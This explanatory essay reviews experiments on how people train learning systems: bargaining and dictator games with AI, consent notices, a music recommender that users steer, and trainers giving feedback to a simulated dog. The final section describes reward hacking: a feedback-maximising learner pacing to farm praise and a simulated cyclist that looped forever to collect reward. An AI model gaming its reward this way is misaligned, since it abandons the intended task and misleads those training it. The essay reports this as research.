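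This suggests that people take an AI's goal into account, though it's hard to say what they expected. A selfish player should offer both the profit-maximising AI and the random bot as little as possible, since the AI should take any amount and the bot is equally likely to accept a small offer and a large one. Perhaps participants expected the profit-maximising AI to hold out for more, or felt that something with a goal deserved a better offer. Participants were also making offers to the AI, rather than responding to its offers in order to change what it did next.

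Many people may assume that an AI is calculating even if nobody tells them its goal. *Lay belief about AI and its decision-making* (2026) reports a survey in which 100 people rated how a typical person or an AI makes decisions, on a scale from 1 (feeling) to 9 (reason). The average rating was 8.35 for the AI and 4.33 for the person.

In the main experiment, 626 other participants played one round of the ultimatum game for $1. The researchers told some that the proposer was an AI and others that it was another participant, and everyone was offered 10 cents. Of those who thought the offer came from an AI, 49.2% accepted, compared with 37.5% of those who thought it came from a person. Participants also rated the AI as more driven by reason, and the researchers argue that this belief made them respond more rationally.

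The difference in acceptance is solid because participants were randomly assigned to the descriptions, but the explanation is less certain. Participants rated the proposer after answering the offer, so some may have adjusted their ratings to justify their choice. The researchers also acknowledge that people may simply expect less fairness from an AI.

The experiment used a single round so that nobody would have a reason to train the proposer. By itself, its result counts against the prediction, because people who saw the AI as a cold calculator punished it less. In the earlier formula, believing that an AI is calculating may raise the immediate payoff from accepting a low offer, u(f), because the offer feels less like an insult. If the AI is also learning, the same belief can make a rejection more useful, through w·V(b(f)). These two effects work against each other, and the experiment measured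 only the first.

Seeing an AI as selfish can also make people more hostile. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* reports that in all five games it studied, including the ultimatum game, people dealing with an AI made decisions that lowered payoffs. PsyPost's *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (2026) describes a similar set of five games played with ChatGPT, in which participants expected it to be self-serving and less fair than a human, and offered it less money. They seem to have been protecting themselves from the AI rather than trying to improve it.

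*Ultimatum Bargaining* (Ozkes, Hanaki and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to testing the prediction. It compared how people treated an algorithm that mimicked human behaviour, one that optimised its gains and one that was not explained. In general, people treated all three alike. This gives reason to doubt that describing an AI's goal has much effect by itself. But people were playing against algorithms that did not learn, so they could not influence later offers. The goal might matter more if they could.

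Ozkes and colleagues found that people were more willing to give up money when the algorithm's earnings went to a human. Similarly, in *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) had players take turns making offers, and responders accepted more unfair offers from an AI when another participant could benefit from its earnings. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) labelled some human players as AI, and those players earned about 18% less per round. However, the gap was almost the same whether the researchers described the supposed AI as independent or as acting for a human.

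A trainer who hears that an AI "maximises its own earnings" may also want to know who gets the money. Fu and colleagues mention that Walmart has used chatbots to negotiate prices with its suppliers. A supplier might feel differently about rejecting an offer that would enrich Walmart than about rejecting one from an AI whose earnings go to nobody, as in most laboratory games.

The prediction is that training the AI leads people to add more rejections when it maximises its earnings than when it matches fairness. Testing this properly would need at least four groups. Researchers would tell half of the participants that the AI maximises its earnings and the other half that it matches fairness. Within each half, they would tell some people that the AI is learning from their answers and others that it has finished learning. Without the groups who face an AI that has finished learning, researchers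 couldn't tell whether people were teaching the AI or just disliked its goal.

The researchers would also have to explain how the AI matches fairness and ask participants beforehand what split they consider fair. Offers of around $4 would be the most informative, because many people find them acceptable but not quite fair, and a few extra rejections at that level can change what a reward-maximising proposer offers.

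## Do trainers think ahead? Training an AI to answer offers or to divide money

In the bargaining experiments described so far, a trainer who plans ahead and one who simply refuses unfair offers behave alike. To tell them apart, researchers need a game in which a trainer who plans ahead would answer differently.

In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, Treiman and colleagues again had participants accept or reject offers, but the AI would learn to answer offers instead of making them. People would then make proposals to it in a follow-up session. Across three experiments, the researchers told some participants that they were training an AI to answer their own proposals, told others that it would answer other people's proposals, and told the rest nothing about training.

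### An AI that will answer your own offers

Suppose the AI copies its trainer. Someone who accepts an offer of $2 out of $10 gets $2 today and teaches the AI to accept $2. When they meet it again, they can offer it $2 and keep $8. If they instead reject everything below $4, they get nothing today, and the AI will also learn to reject anything below $4, so they will later have to offer it $4 and keep only $6. Rejecting low offers therefore costs them $2 now and another $2 every time they make the AI an offer.

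Both terms in the earlier formula, the immediate payoff u(f) and the value of the lesson w·V(b(f)), now favour accepting. A trainer who wants money should accept every offer, even a very small one, no matter how little they care about the future. A trainer who wants to help the strangers who will make proposals to the AI should also accept every offer, because those strangers will keep more if the AI accepts low offers.

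Participants rejected unfair offers anyway. Treiman and colleagues take this as a sign that people rely more on intuition than on deliberation when they train an AI. On this reading, people follow the social norm of refusing an unfair split without working out how their refusal will affect the AI.

The result is strong evidence against the idea that trainers understood the set-up and were trying to earn as much as possible, but weaker evidence that they relied on intuition. The researchers contrast intuition driven by social norms with deliberation aimed at personal gain, yet someone might also deliberate and decide that an AI ought to reject unfair offers. Teaching it to do so may not cost them much, since a person who plans to offer $5 in the follow-up session loses nothing in that session by having taught the AI to reject $2.

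Participants may also have misunderstood what the AI would do. To see why accepting offers would benefit them, they had to realise that the AI would later take over their role of answering offers, and that they would be the ones making offers to it. Anyone who missed this could easily have relied on the more familiar idea that refusing bad offers discourages them. They would still have been thinking ahead, but with the wrong mental model of the AI.

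Researchers could separate these explanations by asking participants what the AI will do with a $2 offer if its trainer has always rejected $2. People who misunderstood will answer incorrectly, and should accept more offers once somebody explains the right answer. Those who want a fair AI will answer correctly and keep rejecting offers. Those who act on intuition might accept more if they had to think before each response.

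If a company built a negotiating assistant by copying its customers' answers, the assistant could turn down deals that would have made its owner money. A designer who assumed that trainers were clever and selfish would expect customers to have exaggerated their willingness to accept low offers, and would correct for this by making the assistant reject even more of them.

### Dividing money when nobody can refuse

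In the dictator game, one player, the dictator, decides how to divide some money, and the other, the receiver, has to take what they are given. The receiver can't punish a low offer, so the dictator doesn't need to guess how they will react.

Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility*, used this game to test whether people divide money more fairly when their choices also train an AI that will divide money for others. They recruited 322 students in Frankfurt in the summer of 2020 and made half of them dictators. Everyone first earned 1,200 points, worth €12, by searching grids of zeros and ones for a particular sequence, so both players had an equal claim to the money.

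Each dictator then chose between two preset splits in each of 30 rounds. One option, which the researchers call selfish, always gave the dictator at least as much as the other. In one round, for example, the dictator could take 620 points and leave the receiver 410, or take 580 and leave 790. The generous option there gave the dictator 40 fewer points and the receiver 380 more. In another round, it gave the dictator 360 fewer and the receiver only 120 more. In 18 of the 30 rounds, the dictator did better with one option and the receiver with the other.

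A random forest, an algorithm that takes a vote among many simple decision trees, learned from these choices and picked a split on the dictator's behalf in a 31st round. The researchers paid out one of the first 30 rounds, drawn at random, plus the AI's round, so the AI's one decision counted toward pay as much as the dictator's 30 combined. When they later trained the algorithm on 24 of each person's choices, it correctly predicted 82% of the other six.

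Before they could start, dictators read an explanation of the algorithm and had to correctly answer questions about where it got its data and whose money it would divide. Misunderstanding is therefore a less likely explanation for what they did.

The researchers varied who would be affected by the AI and what the dictator stood to gain from it:

| Who the AI divided money for | The dictator's stake in the AI's decisions | Dictators | Selfish choices, all rounds | Selfish choices when interests conflicted |
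|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own pair | Dictator's share | 34 | 70% | 66% |
| Own pair and a later pair | Dictator's share in own pair only | 34 | 71% | 68% |
| Own pair and a later pair | Also half of what the later dictator got | 30 | 73% | 73% |
| Own pair and a later pair | Also half of what the later dictator or the later receiver got, at random | 31 | 59% | 48% |
| Own pair | Dictator's or receiver's share, at random | 32 | 64% | 58% |

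Telling dictators that their choices would also affect a later pair made no detectable difference (p = 0.71 when interests conflicted). But with only 34 people in each group, the data are compatible with anything from about 10 percentage points fewer selfish choices to 15 points more. Giving dictators half of the later dictator's earnings didn't significantly change how selfish they were.

Dictators who might receive half of the later receiver's earnings, rather than the later dictator's, made the selfish choice 48% of the time when interests conflicted, compared with 73% for those who were certain to share the later dictator's earnings (p < 0.001). Klockmann and colleagues conclude that people take responsibility for what they teach an AI only if its decisions could hurt them too.

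### Is it just self-interest?

A dictator who might end up with the receiver's money has a selfish reason to teach the AI to be generous. Klockmann and colleagues argue that this reason was too weak to explain the change. The dictators were certain to receive the dictator's share from both the round drawn for payment and the AI's round. The gamble affected only the smaller payment from the later pair. On average, 90% of their financial stake was in the dictator's share and 10% in the receiver's.

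Someone who cared only about money should therefore give up a point only if the receiver would gain more than nine. That was possible in 3 of the 18 rounds in which interests conflicted, so this person would choose selfishly 83% of the time. Participants actually chose selfishly 48% of the time. The true incentive to give up points was even weaker, because the later dictator supplied half of the data for the AI that divided the later pair's money.

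However, this comparison makes the argument look stronger than it is, because dictators were more generous than a money-maximiser in every group. The change in their choices is what needs explaining. The gamble should lower a money-maximiser's selfish choices from 100% to 83%, a fall of 17 points. The observed fall was 25 points, with a rough 95% confidence interval of 16 to 33, so self-interest could account for a good part of it. The researchers' own estimates suggest the same for dictators who were ahead of the receiver. The weight these dictators put on the receiver's money rose by 0.16, when the incentive alone would have raised it by 0.10. For dictators who were behind, the weight rose by 0.29, which is much harder to explain by self-interest.

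The better evidence comes from the dictators who had no later pair to think about but might swap shares with their own receiver in the AI's round. They had more to gain from a generous AI, since 25% of the money that mattered to them was the receiver's. Self-interest should therefore have made them choose selfishly less often than the dictators whose gamble involved a later pair, but they did so more often, 58% of the time compared with 48%. This difference is also the less certain one, because its p-value of 0.039 no longer meets the usual 5% threshold after the researchers correct for the number of comparisons they made.

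Klockmann and colleagues suggest that dictators' uncertainty about their own position encouraged them to look beyond their own interests. They compare this to the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment in which people choose the rules of a society without knowing what place they will have in it. They also mention that pessimistic dictators may have overestimated their chance of getting the worse share, and so acted out of self-interest based on a mistaken belief.

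Response times give some support to the idea that people were thinking harder. Dictators who might receive the later receiver's money spent an average of 13.9 seconds on each choice, compared with 9.9 seconds for those who were certain to share the later dictator's money. However, the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, and slower choices don't necessarily involve planning. The slower dictators may have taken longer because their payment rule was more complicated, or because they were torn between two options for reasons unrelated to planning.

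### When other people also train the AI

The dictators in these experiments had far more influence over the AI than most trainers do. In a companion study, Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Diffused Pivotality*, changed how much of the AI's data came from each person. Dictators faced the same 30 choices, and the main comparison covers 127 of them:

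| Dictator's share of the AI's data | Who the AI divided money for | Dictators | Selfish choices, all rounds | Selfish choices when interests conflicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Own pair | 34 | 70% | 66% |
| 100% | A different pair | 30 | 71% | 69% |
| 50% | Own pair and an earlier pair | 34 | 77% | 80% |
| 1% | Own pair | 29 | 79% | 80% |

When interests conflicted, dictators who supplied half or only 1% of the training data made the selfish choice about 14 percentage points more often than those who trained their own pair's AI alone (p = 0.010 and p = 0.019, respectively).

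Klockmann and colleagues conclude that people behave more selfishly when they share responsibility for the AI's decision, because the other trainers give them an excuse. Dictators with a small share of the data also had less of a personal stake in what the AI learned, but this doesn't seem to explain their behavior. Dictators who trained an AI for a different pair had no stake, because somebody else's choices trained the AI that determined their own pay, and they were no more selfish than people who trained an AI for themselves.

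A calculating trainer also has little reason to react to the size of their share of the training data in this game. The split a person prefers today is generally the one they would want the AI to choose for the same pair tomorrow. In the notation used earlier, u(f) and V(b(f)) rank the options in the same order, so giving the second term less weight shouldn't change which option is best. A person should be just as generous or selfish whether they provide 1% of the data or 100%. But the share did make a difference, which suggests that people were responding to how it felt to be in charge.

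Sharing the training with one other person had about as much effect as sharing it with 99 others. If this holds for larger groups, a company can't make raters feel much more responsible by cutting its pool from 10,000 to 100. It would have to make each rater solely responsible for something.

The two studies use the same 34 dictators as their baseline, but that group doesn't seem to have distorted both results by being unusually generous. Counting the groups from the first study who faced no gamble, 128 dictators were the only trainers of at least one pair's AI, and they chose selfishly about 69% of the time when interests conflicted. The 63 who shared the training of every AI they influenced did so 80% of the time. The gap is a little smaller than in the published comparisons but unlikely to be due to chance.

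To measure what dictators believed about the other trainers, the researchers asked everyone except the baseline group, after the 30 choices, to predict what an AI trained on other people's choices would do in several new situations, and paid them for correct answers. Dictators chose selfishly 9 percentage points more often for each additional selfish decision they predicted in three of these situations. The link was strongest, at 13.5 points, among those who trained an AI for a different pair. Among those who supplied 1% of the data, it was 5 points and not statistically significant.

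Klockmann and colleagues infer that people use other trainers' selfishness to justify their own, and no longer need this justification once their data barely affect the AI. The results may not support this inference. The difference between 13.5 and 5 points could be chance. People also made their predictions after their own choices, so selfish people may have assumed that everybody else is selfish too.

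The published version of this work, *Artificial intelligence, distributional fairness, and pivotality* (Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval, 2025), adds that the diffusion of responsibility leads to algorithms that favour selfish decisions. The algorithm can also magnify the change in its data. If people choose selfishly 80% of the time in a situation, an algorithm that always picks the more likely option will choose selfishly every time.

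People would therefore seem more selfish to a designer who pooled everyone's choices than to one who had each person train a separate AI. It's not clear which impression is more accurate. Every dictator in both studies knew an AI was involved, so we can't tell from the results how these students would have divided the money if no algorithm had been learning from anyone.

### Do people train AI to be fair for strangers?

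In the first dictator study, learning that the AI would also affect strangers did not make dictators fairer. This appears to contradict the finding that people reject low offers just as much when only strangers will meet the AI.

This contradiction mostly disappears when we look only at comparisons that both teams made. Treiman and colleagues found the extra rejections in the bargaining experiments by comparing trainers with people who had heard nothing about training. Klockmann and colleagues had no such group. If training an AI makes people fairer in general, it would have done so in all of their groups, so their comparisons could not have detected it. Both teams did compare people who trained an AI for themselves with people who trained one only for others, and neither found a difference.

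It's still possible that training an AI has no effect on dictators. Fairness was much more expensive for them than for responders in the 2023 bargaining experiments, who gave up about 5 cents by rejecting every unfair offer. A dictator who chose the generous option whenever interests conflicted gave up an average of about €1.10 in the round drawn for payment, and another €1.60 in the AI's round if it learned to do the same. The responders also saw a reminder about the AI before every offer, whereas the dictators read about it in their instructions.

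The participants also differed, as the bargaining experiments recruited adults online, with an average age of 38 in the first experiment, while the dictators were students, many of them in economics. Studying economics was the only personal characteristic that clearly predicted how often dictators chose the selfish option across the first study as a whole.

Perhaps the most important difference is whether unfairness hurts or benefits the trainer. A responder who rejects $2 is the victim of the unfair offer and is teaching the AI to treat people like them better. A dictator who chooses fairly gives up an advantage and teaches the AI to take the same advantage away from future dictators. The dictators became much fairer when they might become receivers themselves, which is roughly the position responders in the ultimatum game are in from the start. If this explains the results, people should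 train an AI to divide money more fairly after playing a few rounds as receivers, even if they know they will never be receivers again.

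## Telling people what the algorithm uses: consent notices and recommendation feeds

Privacy regulations increasingly require companies that train AI on people's behaviour to disclose the training and get explicit consent. If people's beliefs about a learning system change the data it learns from, these notices should change the data too. The notices are also a convenient way to study the effect, because researchers can change the wording and keep everything else the same.

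### Who agrees, who knows and who reads

In *Opting In?*, Treiman and colleagues separate three ways a consent notice could alter training data. The first is selection, since people who agree to AI training may differ from people who refuse, and the data would then change even if nobody acted differently. The second is awareness, if knowing that an AI is learning is enough to change what people do. The third is engagement with the details, if people change their behaviour only after reading how their data will be used.

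Participants again decided whether to accept splits of money in the ultimatum game. In the first experiment, the researchers varied whether people could opt in to AI training and whether they could read how their answers would train an AI for future participants. Most people opted in, and most chose not to read the information. Those who opted in without reading it behaved much like people who knew nothing about any training, while those who read it rejected more unfair offers.

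Awareness alone therefore seems to do little. This is slightly surprising, because the earlier bargaining experiments had not ruled out that the word "training" was enough to change how people played. But trainers in the 2023 experiments saw a reminder before every offer, and a consent question that people answer and forget may just have less effect.

Selection could have little effect when most people agreed. Suppose nine in ten people consent, and the tenth would have rejected unfair offers at a rate 20 percentage points higher than the others. Losing that person lowers the average rejection rate by only two points. Selection could matter much more on a service where half of the users refuse, and the way a company presents the choice may affect who refuses. Lin and Strulov-Shlain (2024) study this problem in *Choice Architecture, Privacy Valuations, and Selection Bias in Consumer Data*.

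### Did reading cause the extra rejections?

Because people chose whether to open the notice, the behaviour of those who read it is limited evidence of the notice's effect. People who open a notice about AI training may be more conscientious than average, or more suspicious of AI, and might have rejected more unfair offers even without reading it.

If reading the notice has no effect and readers are simply stricter to begin with, non-readers should reject fewer unfair offers than people told nothing about training. Suppose 30% of people are strict types who read notices and reject 65% of unfair offers, and everyone else rejects 50%. The uninformed group, which contains both types, should then reject 54.5%, and the non-readers 50%. Treiman and colleagues found that the two groups behaved similarly, but this is only weak evidence against the explanation, because an experiment can easily miss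 a gap of 4.5 points.

Researchers could get a firmer estimate by comparing everyone who was offered the information with everyone who wasn't, since the researchers controlled who got the offer. If the offer raised rejections by 3 points overall, and 30% of the people offered the information read it, then reading it raised rejections by about 10 points among readers, provided the offer had no effect on people who didn't read it. Researchers could also make a random half of participants read the notice.

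The second experiment compared brief notices with detailed ones. People spent a similar amount of time reading both, and their behaviour changed in similar ways. People who spend the same time on a longer text must be skimming it or stopping early, so the experiment is better evidence that people don't absorb long notices than that knowing more about the algorithm would make no difference to them.

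Treiman and colleagues point out that the resulting dataset mixes informed and uninformed people. Suppose a quarter of a company's users have read the notice and reject 70% of $3 offers, while the rest reject 50%. The average is 55%, which describes neither group. If the readers are also older, a model trained on the data will learn that older customers reject more low offers. If the company then redesigns its consent page and fewer people read it, customers will seem to have become more lenient. The company could measure the difference between the groups by logging who opened the notice. But it couldn't simply subtract that difference, because some of it may come from the kind of people who open notices rather than from the notice itself.

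### A music player that ignored its listeners

Cen and colleagues showed the information to every participant. They built a music player and recruited 750 people through CloudResearch Connect, an online pool of study participants. They kept 657 after excluding people who had technical problems, failed attention checks or behaved in extremely unusual ways.

Each participant listened for two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike, skip or restart any song. The player picked songs at random from a bank of 196, whatever the listener did. Everyone therefore used the same "algorithm", and only what the researchers told them varied.

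At the start, a random half of participants read that the study aimed to learn what music the general population likes. The others read that an algorithm would learn their own preferences and recommend music to them at the end. Everyone then did a warm-up session. Before the second session, some participants were told that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, others that it would give more weight to how long they spent on each song, and the rest were told nothing new.

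People who heard that likes and dislikes mattered used those buttons on 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for people who heard that listening time mattered. Those who got no new information fell in between. After adjusting for the warm-up session, Cen and colleagues estimate that the message about likes and dislikes raised button use by about three songs and the message about listening time lowered it by about the same amount.

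The message about listening time had much less effect on how long people listened, and the average time per song barely changed. Listeners could still have been steering, because staying longer on favourites and cutting other songs short can leave the average unchanged. That behaviour would make listening times more spread out. The spread did increase by roughly a fifth, but the increase was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons.

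The promise of recommendations had broader effects. People who expected them liked or disliked 3.6 more songs, skipped 3 more within the first five seconds, and clicked the player's other controls about 7 more times. They spent roughly a fifth less time on each song. Cen and colleagues suggest that these listeners were sifting quickly through the songs to give the algorithm more to learn from. If so, they gave up some immediate enjoyment, u(f) in the earlier formula, for better music later.

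The promise mostly made active people more active. With it, the share of participants who used the like and dislike buttons on more than 20 songs rose from 6% to 17%, but about 15% used them at most once with or without the promise. By contrast, what people heard about the algorithm affected whether they used the buttons at all. Only 4% of those who heard that likes mattered used them at most once, compared with 15% of those who heard nothing new and 23% of those who heard about listening time.

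### Pleasing the experimenter

Cen and colleagues give several reasons to think that participants who heard that the algorithm tracks likes weren't pressing "like" only to be helpful. People who heard about listening time used the like and dislike buttons less, though their message didn't mention buttons. The promise of recommendations increased clicks on controls that nobody had mentioned. Each participant also saw only one description of the study, so they could hardly guess what the researchers were comparing. The promise led people under 35 to make 5.6 more quick skips, compared with 1.3 more among older participants.

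These arguments are not equally good. Someone eager to please could easily infer from a message about listening time that the buttons no longer mattered, and there is no reason to expect younger and older people to try to please in the same way. The effect of the promise is harder to explain this way, but the promise changed several beliefs at once. It gave listeners something to gain and implied that their own choices would determine the result, whereas the other group's choices would only add to data about the general population. It may also have made the session more interesting.

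Cen and colleagues did not find that the messages had a significantly larger effect on people who expected recommendations than on people who would get none. This fits poorly with strategic feedback, because a listener who wants good recommendations has more reason to care what the algorithm tracks. The study's estimates are imprecise, though, and the experiment could have missed a difference even if the message about likes was more than twice as effective in one group as in the other. Still, the same puzzle came up in the bargaining experiments, where people rejected low offers about as often when only strangers stood to benefit.

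Habit is one possible explanation. Cen and colleagues suggest that people who expected recommendations fell back on a belief from real music services, that pressing "like" is the best way to shape what comes next. Consistent with this, the promise of recommendations led people who used such services more than once a week to rate 4.7 more songs, compared with 1.5 more for less frequent users (p = 0.03 for the difference). But frequent users also have more to gain from good recommendations, so deliberate steering would explain the result equally well.

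Many participants may not have noticed that they were adapting. When asked afterwards, 53% said they had probably or definitely changed how they interacted with songs between sessions. Those who didn't report a change also responded to the messages, and the researchers found no significant difference between the two groups. Companies therefore can't rely on asking users whether they are steering an algorithm.

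### Steering in everyday life

Cen and colleagues asked participants about their own apps, "Do you ever try to 'talk' to your algorithm or 'hide' things from it?" About 47% clearly described doing so, 28% did not, and the remaining answers were unclear. These figures are rough because the researchers had ChatGPT sort the answers in ten separate sessions, and the share it counted as strategic had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. The question also included examples of the behaviour, which may have prompted some people to say yes.

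The individual answers are more convincing than the percentages. One participant hated a song by the band Blink-182 but gave it a thumbs-up during the experiment because they wanted more punk. Others described keeping several YouTube accounts, browsing privately so that a passing curiosity wouldn't affect their recommendations, and playing music they disliked to mislead the algorithm.

Later research suggests that people also try to train the algorithm for others. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) surveyed 100 users of online platforms. Most had deliberately tried to shape their own recommendations, and 32 had tried to influence what other people saw. One had ignored a post in the hope that the platform would show it to fewer people. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) describes how users' "folk theories", their own explanations of how an algorithm works, guide these efforts. It cites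 TikTok users who changed whom they followed and what they shared, partly to counter the suppression of marginalised groups in other people's feeds.

### What a service gets wrong when a viewer hides a liking

Cen and colleagues give the example of someone who enjoys a cat video but doesn't want a feed full of them. This person acts on what they think the service tracks, and the consequences depend on whether they are right.

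Suppose the viewer wants one cat video a day. The service shows ten a day to anyone who seems interested and none to anyone who doesn't. If no algorithm were learning from their choices, the viewer would watch each 60-second video to the end and tap "like".

| What the viewer thinks the service uses | What the viewer does | If it really uses viewing time | If it really uses likes |
|---|---|---|---|
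| Neither | Watches 60 seconds, taps "like" | Ten a day | Ten a day |
| Viewing time | Watches 5 seconds, taps "like" | None | Ten a day |
| Likes | Watches 60 seconds, doesn't tap | Ten a day | None |
| Both | Watches 5 seconds, doesn't tap | None | None |

Viewers who guess wrong about what the algorithm uses get the flood of cat videos they were trying to avoid, while those who guess right get none, and the service records that they aren't interested in cats. These viewers like cats but dislike repetition, and the service has no way to represent that. No viewer in the table gets one cat video a day. A button for "I liked this, but one is enough" would let viewers give honest feedback.

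Suppose a service that relied on viewing time announces that it has switched to likes. A viewer who used to close cat videos after 5 seconds can now watch them to the end, as long as they don't tap "like". Their viewing time rises twelvefold although their taste hasn't changed, and an analyst might credit the new algorithm with finding better cat videos.

Likes can mislead in a similar way. Cen and colleagues imagine a platform that tests a new algorithm and sees more clicks on "like". Users may like the new suggestions less and be clicking more to push the algorithm towards something else, so the platform could make a mistake by treating the extra likes as a clear reason to adopt it.

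A message to users can also have effects that outlast it. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised test of a temporary campaign to promote a social good on a real platform. Users changed what they engaged with, the recommender learned from the change, and the platform became more engaging even after the campaign had ended. This can happen whether or not users are thinking about the algorithm. So a company can't undo a notice's effects on its data just by taking the notice down.

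### The designer's dilemma

People have a good claim to know what a system learns from them. Telling them changes what it learns and may also reduce the amount of data it gets. In *AI and the Dynamic Supply of Training Data*, Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues (2024) study contributors to the photo site Unsplash whose work became training data for commercial AI. They note that creators can restrict access to existing work, change what they make next, or stop making anything.

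Even when a company tells users nothing about what its algorithm tracks, their guesses about it affect the data. In the music experiment, people who were told nothing used the like and dislike buttons more than those who were told that listening time mattered. They apparently already believed that likes count. A company that explains nothing also has no record of what its users guessed.

Many chatbot users have to guess in this way. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) found that all six AI developers it examined appear to train on users' chats by default, under privacy policies that often lack essential information. Vagueness may also discourage people from sharing data. In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff*, Erlei and Bizer (2026) offered 610 participants AI-personalised shopping baskets in return for data that might leak to pricing algorithms. Telling people that the risk of a leak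 was 30% didn't change how many accepted, but fewer accepted when the size of the risk was unknown. The experiment was about privacy, so it is only suggestive of how people would react to vague statements about training.

Publishing a notice may not inform anyone. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, argue that current transparency rules often fall short of their aims. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026) tested feedback forms for AI products, and most participants said the data disclaimer hadn't changed their understanding of what happened to their data. Some wanted to know who outside the company would see their feedback. Given the finding that only people who read the notice changed their behaviour, a company that wants its data unaffected has an incentive to publish a notice that satisfies the regulator but that nobody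 reads.

How much the changed data matters depends on what the company wants it for, as with the skipped guilty pleasure. The thumbs-up for the hated Blink-182 song works as an instruction to play more punk, but it is bad evidence about whether people enjoy the song. Cen and colleagues leave to future research whether steering gets people better recommendations, since their player chose its songs at random.

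A company could therefore explain its controls fully and measure enjoyment separately, by asking a sample of users what they liked and promising that the answers won't affect their feeds. Some people may not believe the promise, and others may still try to steer their feeds out of habit, just as participants in the bargaining experiments kept rejecting low offers after the training had stopped. The company could measure how much its explanations change behaviour by randomly varying their wording and prominence and recording which version each person saw.

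## Teaching a simulated dog: is a reward an incentive or a message?

Trainers give up nothing by scolding or praising a simulated dog, whereas people who skip a song or turn down $3 give something up whether or not an algorithm is learning. In the earlier notation, u(f) is close to zero for the trainers, so they choose their feedback almost entirely for the behaviour they expect it to produce, b(f). Their expectations depend on why they think the dog will respond. They may think it wants another treat, or that it takes the treat as a sign that it did the right thing.

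*Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) sets out these possibilities as two rival hypotheses about trainers. The first is that trainers expect a feedback-maximising learner, so they use rewards as incentives. The second is that they expect a message-reading learner, which treats each reward or punishment as a comment on whether the action was right. A parent who gives a toddler a sticker for using the toilet might expect the child to use it again to get more stickers, or to infer from the sticker that using the toilet is correct.

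*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) describes how a learner could interpret feedback as a message. The learner starts with all the rules its trainer might be trying to teach, and after each piece of feedback it gives more weight to the rules that fit. It assumes that feedback f, which ranges from −1 to +1, has likelihood 1 / (1 + exp(−2f)) if the action was right and 1 / (1 + exp(2f)) if it was wrong.

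A treat (+1) is then 7.4 times as likely after a right action as after a wrong one. The learner uses treats as evidence of which actions are right and does not try to maximize them. If it had assigned an action a 50% chance of being right, a treat raises that to 88%, praise (+0.5) raises it to 73%, and silence leaves it at 50%.

If the task is to press a lever once, both kinds of learner will press it, so we can't tell which kind the trainer had in mind. The two behave differently when a task takes several steps and the learner can turn back.

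### How praise can keep a dog out of the house

Suppose a dog is three steps from the house. Its trainer gives +2 for each step towards the house and −1 for each step back, and the feedback stops when the dog goes in. A dog that reads this feedback as a message learns that forward steps are right and walks in.

A feedback-maximising dog adds up all the feedback it can expect. With a discount factor of 0.95, walking straight in earns

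2 + 0.95 × 2 + 0.95² × 2 ≈ 5.7

whereas stepping forward and back for ever earns

(2 − 0.95 × 1) / (1 − 0.95²) ≈ 10.8

so this dog never arrives. Its best plan is to walk as far as the last tile before the house and pace back and forth there, which is worth about 12.2.

The trainer could prevent this by raising the penalty for stepping back to more than 1.7, or the reward for the final step to more than 9.2. The dog would also go in if it cared less about the future (a discount factor below about 0.82), or if the effort of each step reduced its reward by 0.4. Real dogs get tired and may not plan far ahead, so owners can probably praise them this way for years without teaching them to pace.

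In one early project, researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for making progress towards a goal. It learned to ride in a loop and, because software doesn't get tired, could keep collecting the reward forever.

### Twenty-four dogs, one step each

Ho and colleagues built a task with such loops. The garden is a three-by-three grid of tiles. The dog starts in the bottom left corner, and the house is in the top right. A path runs up the left side and along the top, and flowerbeds cover the other four tiles. The dog should go up two tiles and then right two, without touching the flowers.

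The dog can also walk in a loop. It can follow the path for three steps, cut down through the flowerbeds for two, and step out again where it began. A trainer who comments on each step will praise four of these six steps, including the one out of the flowers, and scold only two. A feedback-maximising dog would then have a reason to keep circling.

In the first experiment, 39 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, watched 24 different dogs take one step each. They responded on a slider that ran from a mild electric shock (−1) through scolding, doing nothing and praise to a few treats (+1). The 24 steps covered every move a dog could make.

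On average, the feedback for one trip round the circle added up to +1.20, a little more than the value of a full set of treats. In the 2019 paper, which reanalyses the same data, 36 of the 39 participants had rewarded at least one loop that a feedback-maximising dog would exploit. When the researchers asked afterwards whether a dog would prefer two scoldings and four praises or nothing at all, 35 chose the scoldings and praises. So most participants could see that the mixture was attractive, at least when asked directly.

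Only 15 of the participants closely fitted the message hypothesis by rewarding right steps and punishing wrong ones. Another 16 rewarded any step that ended on the path, even if the dog was walking away from the house. Neither hypothesis had predicted this pattern, which makes the loops worse because a dog can earn rewards in both directions. Five of the 16 may have misunderstood the task, since they hadn't mentioned the house when describing it, but the other 11 had mentioned it.

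This experiment is weak evidence about what trainers expect, because they met 24 dogs for one step each and had no reason to worry about a dog going round in circles. Another possible problem is that the slider mixed treats and shocks, which are natural incentives, with praise and scolding, which are natural messages. Ho and colleagues ruled this out with 80 new participants. Half had a slider with only physical feedback, from a shock to a biscuit, and half had one with only words. Loops appeared in the feedback of 36 of the 40 people with the physical slider and 35 of the 40 with the verbal one.

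### One dog that improves

In the next experiment, 37 people each trained one dog for eight "days" of up to six steps. The researchers promised a bonus that depended on how well the dog would later do alone, but paid everyone in full. The dog's behaviour was scripted, and none of the participants suspected that their feedback had no effect. The dog improved over the first five days, performed perfectly on the sixth and seventh, and walked round the circle on the last.

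The trip round the circle still earned +0.67 on average, and 24 of the 37 trainers gave it a positive total. But rewards for correct steps had been shrinking from day to day, so the trip might eventually have stopped earning a positive total. In a follow-up with 41 people, the dog therefore behaved perfectly for seven days before it went round the circle. This time the average was only +0.19, which is not reliably different from zero.

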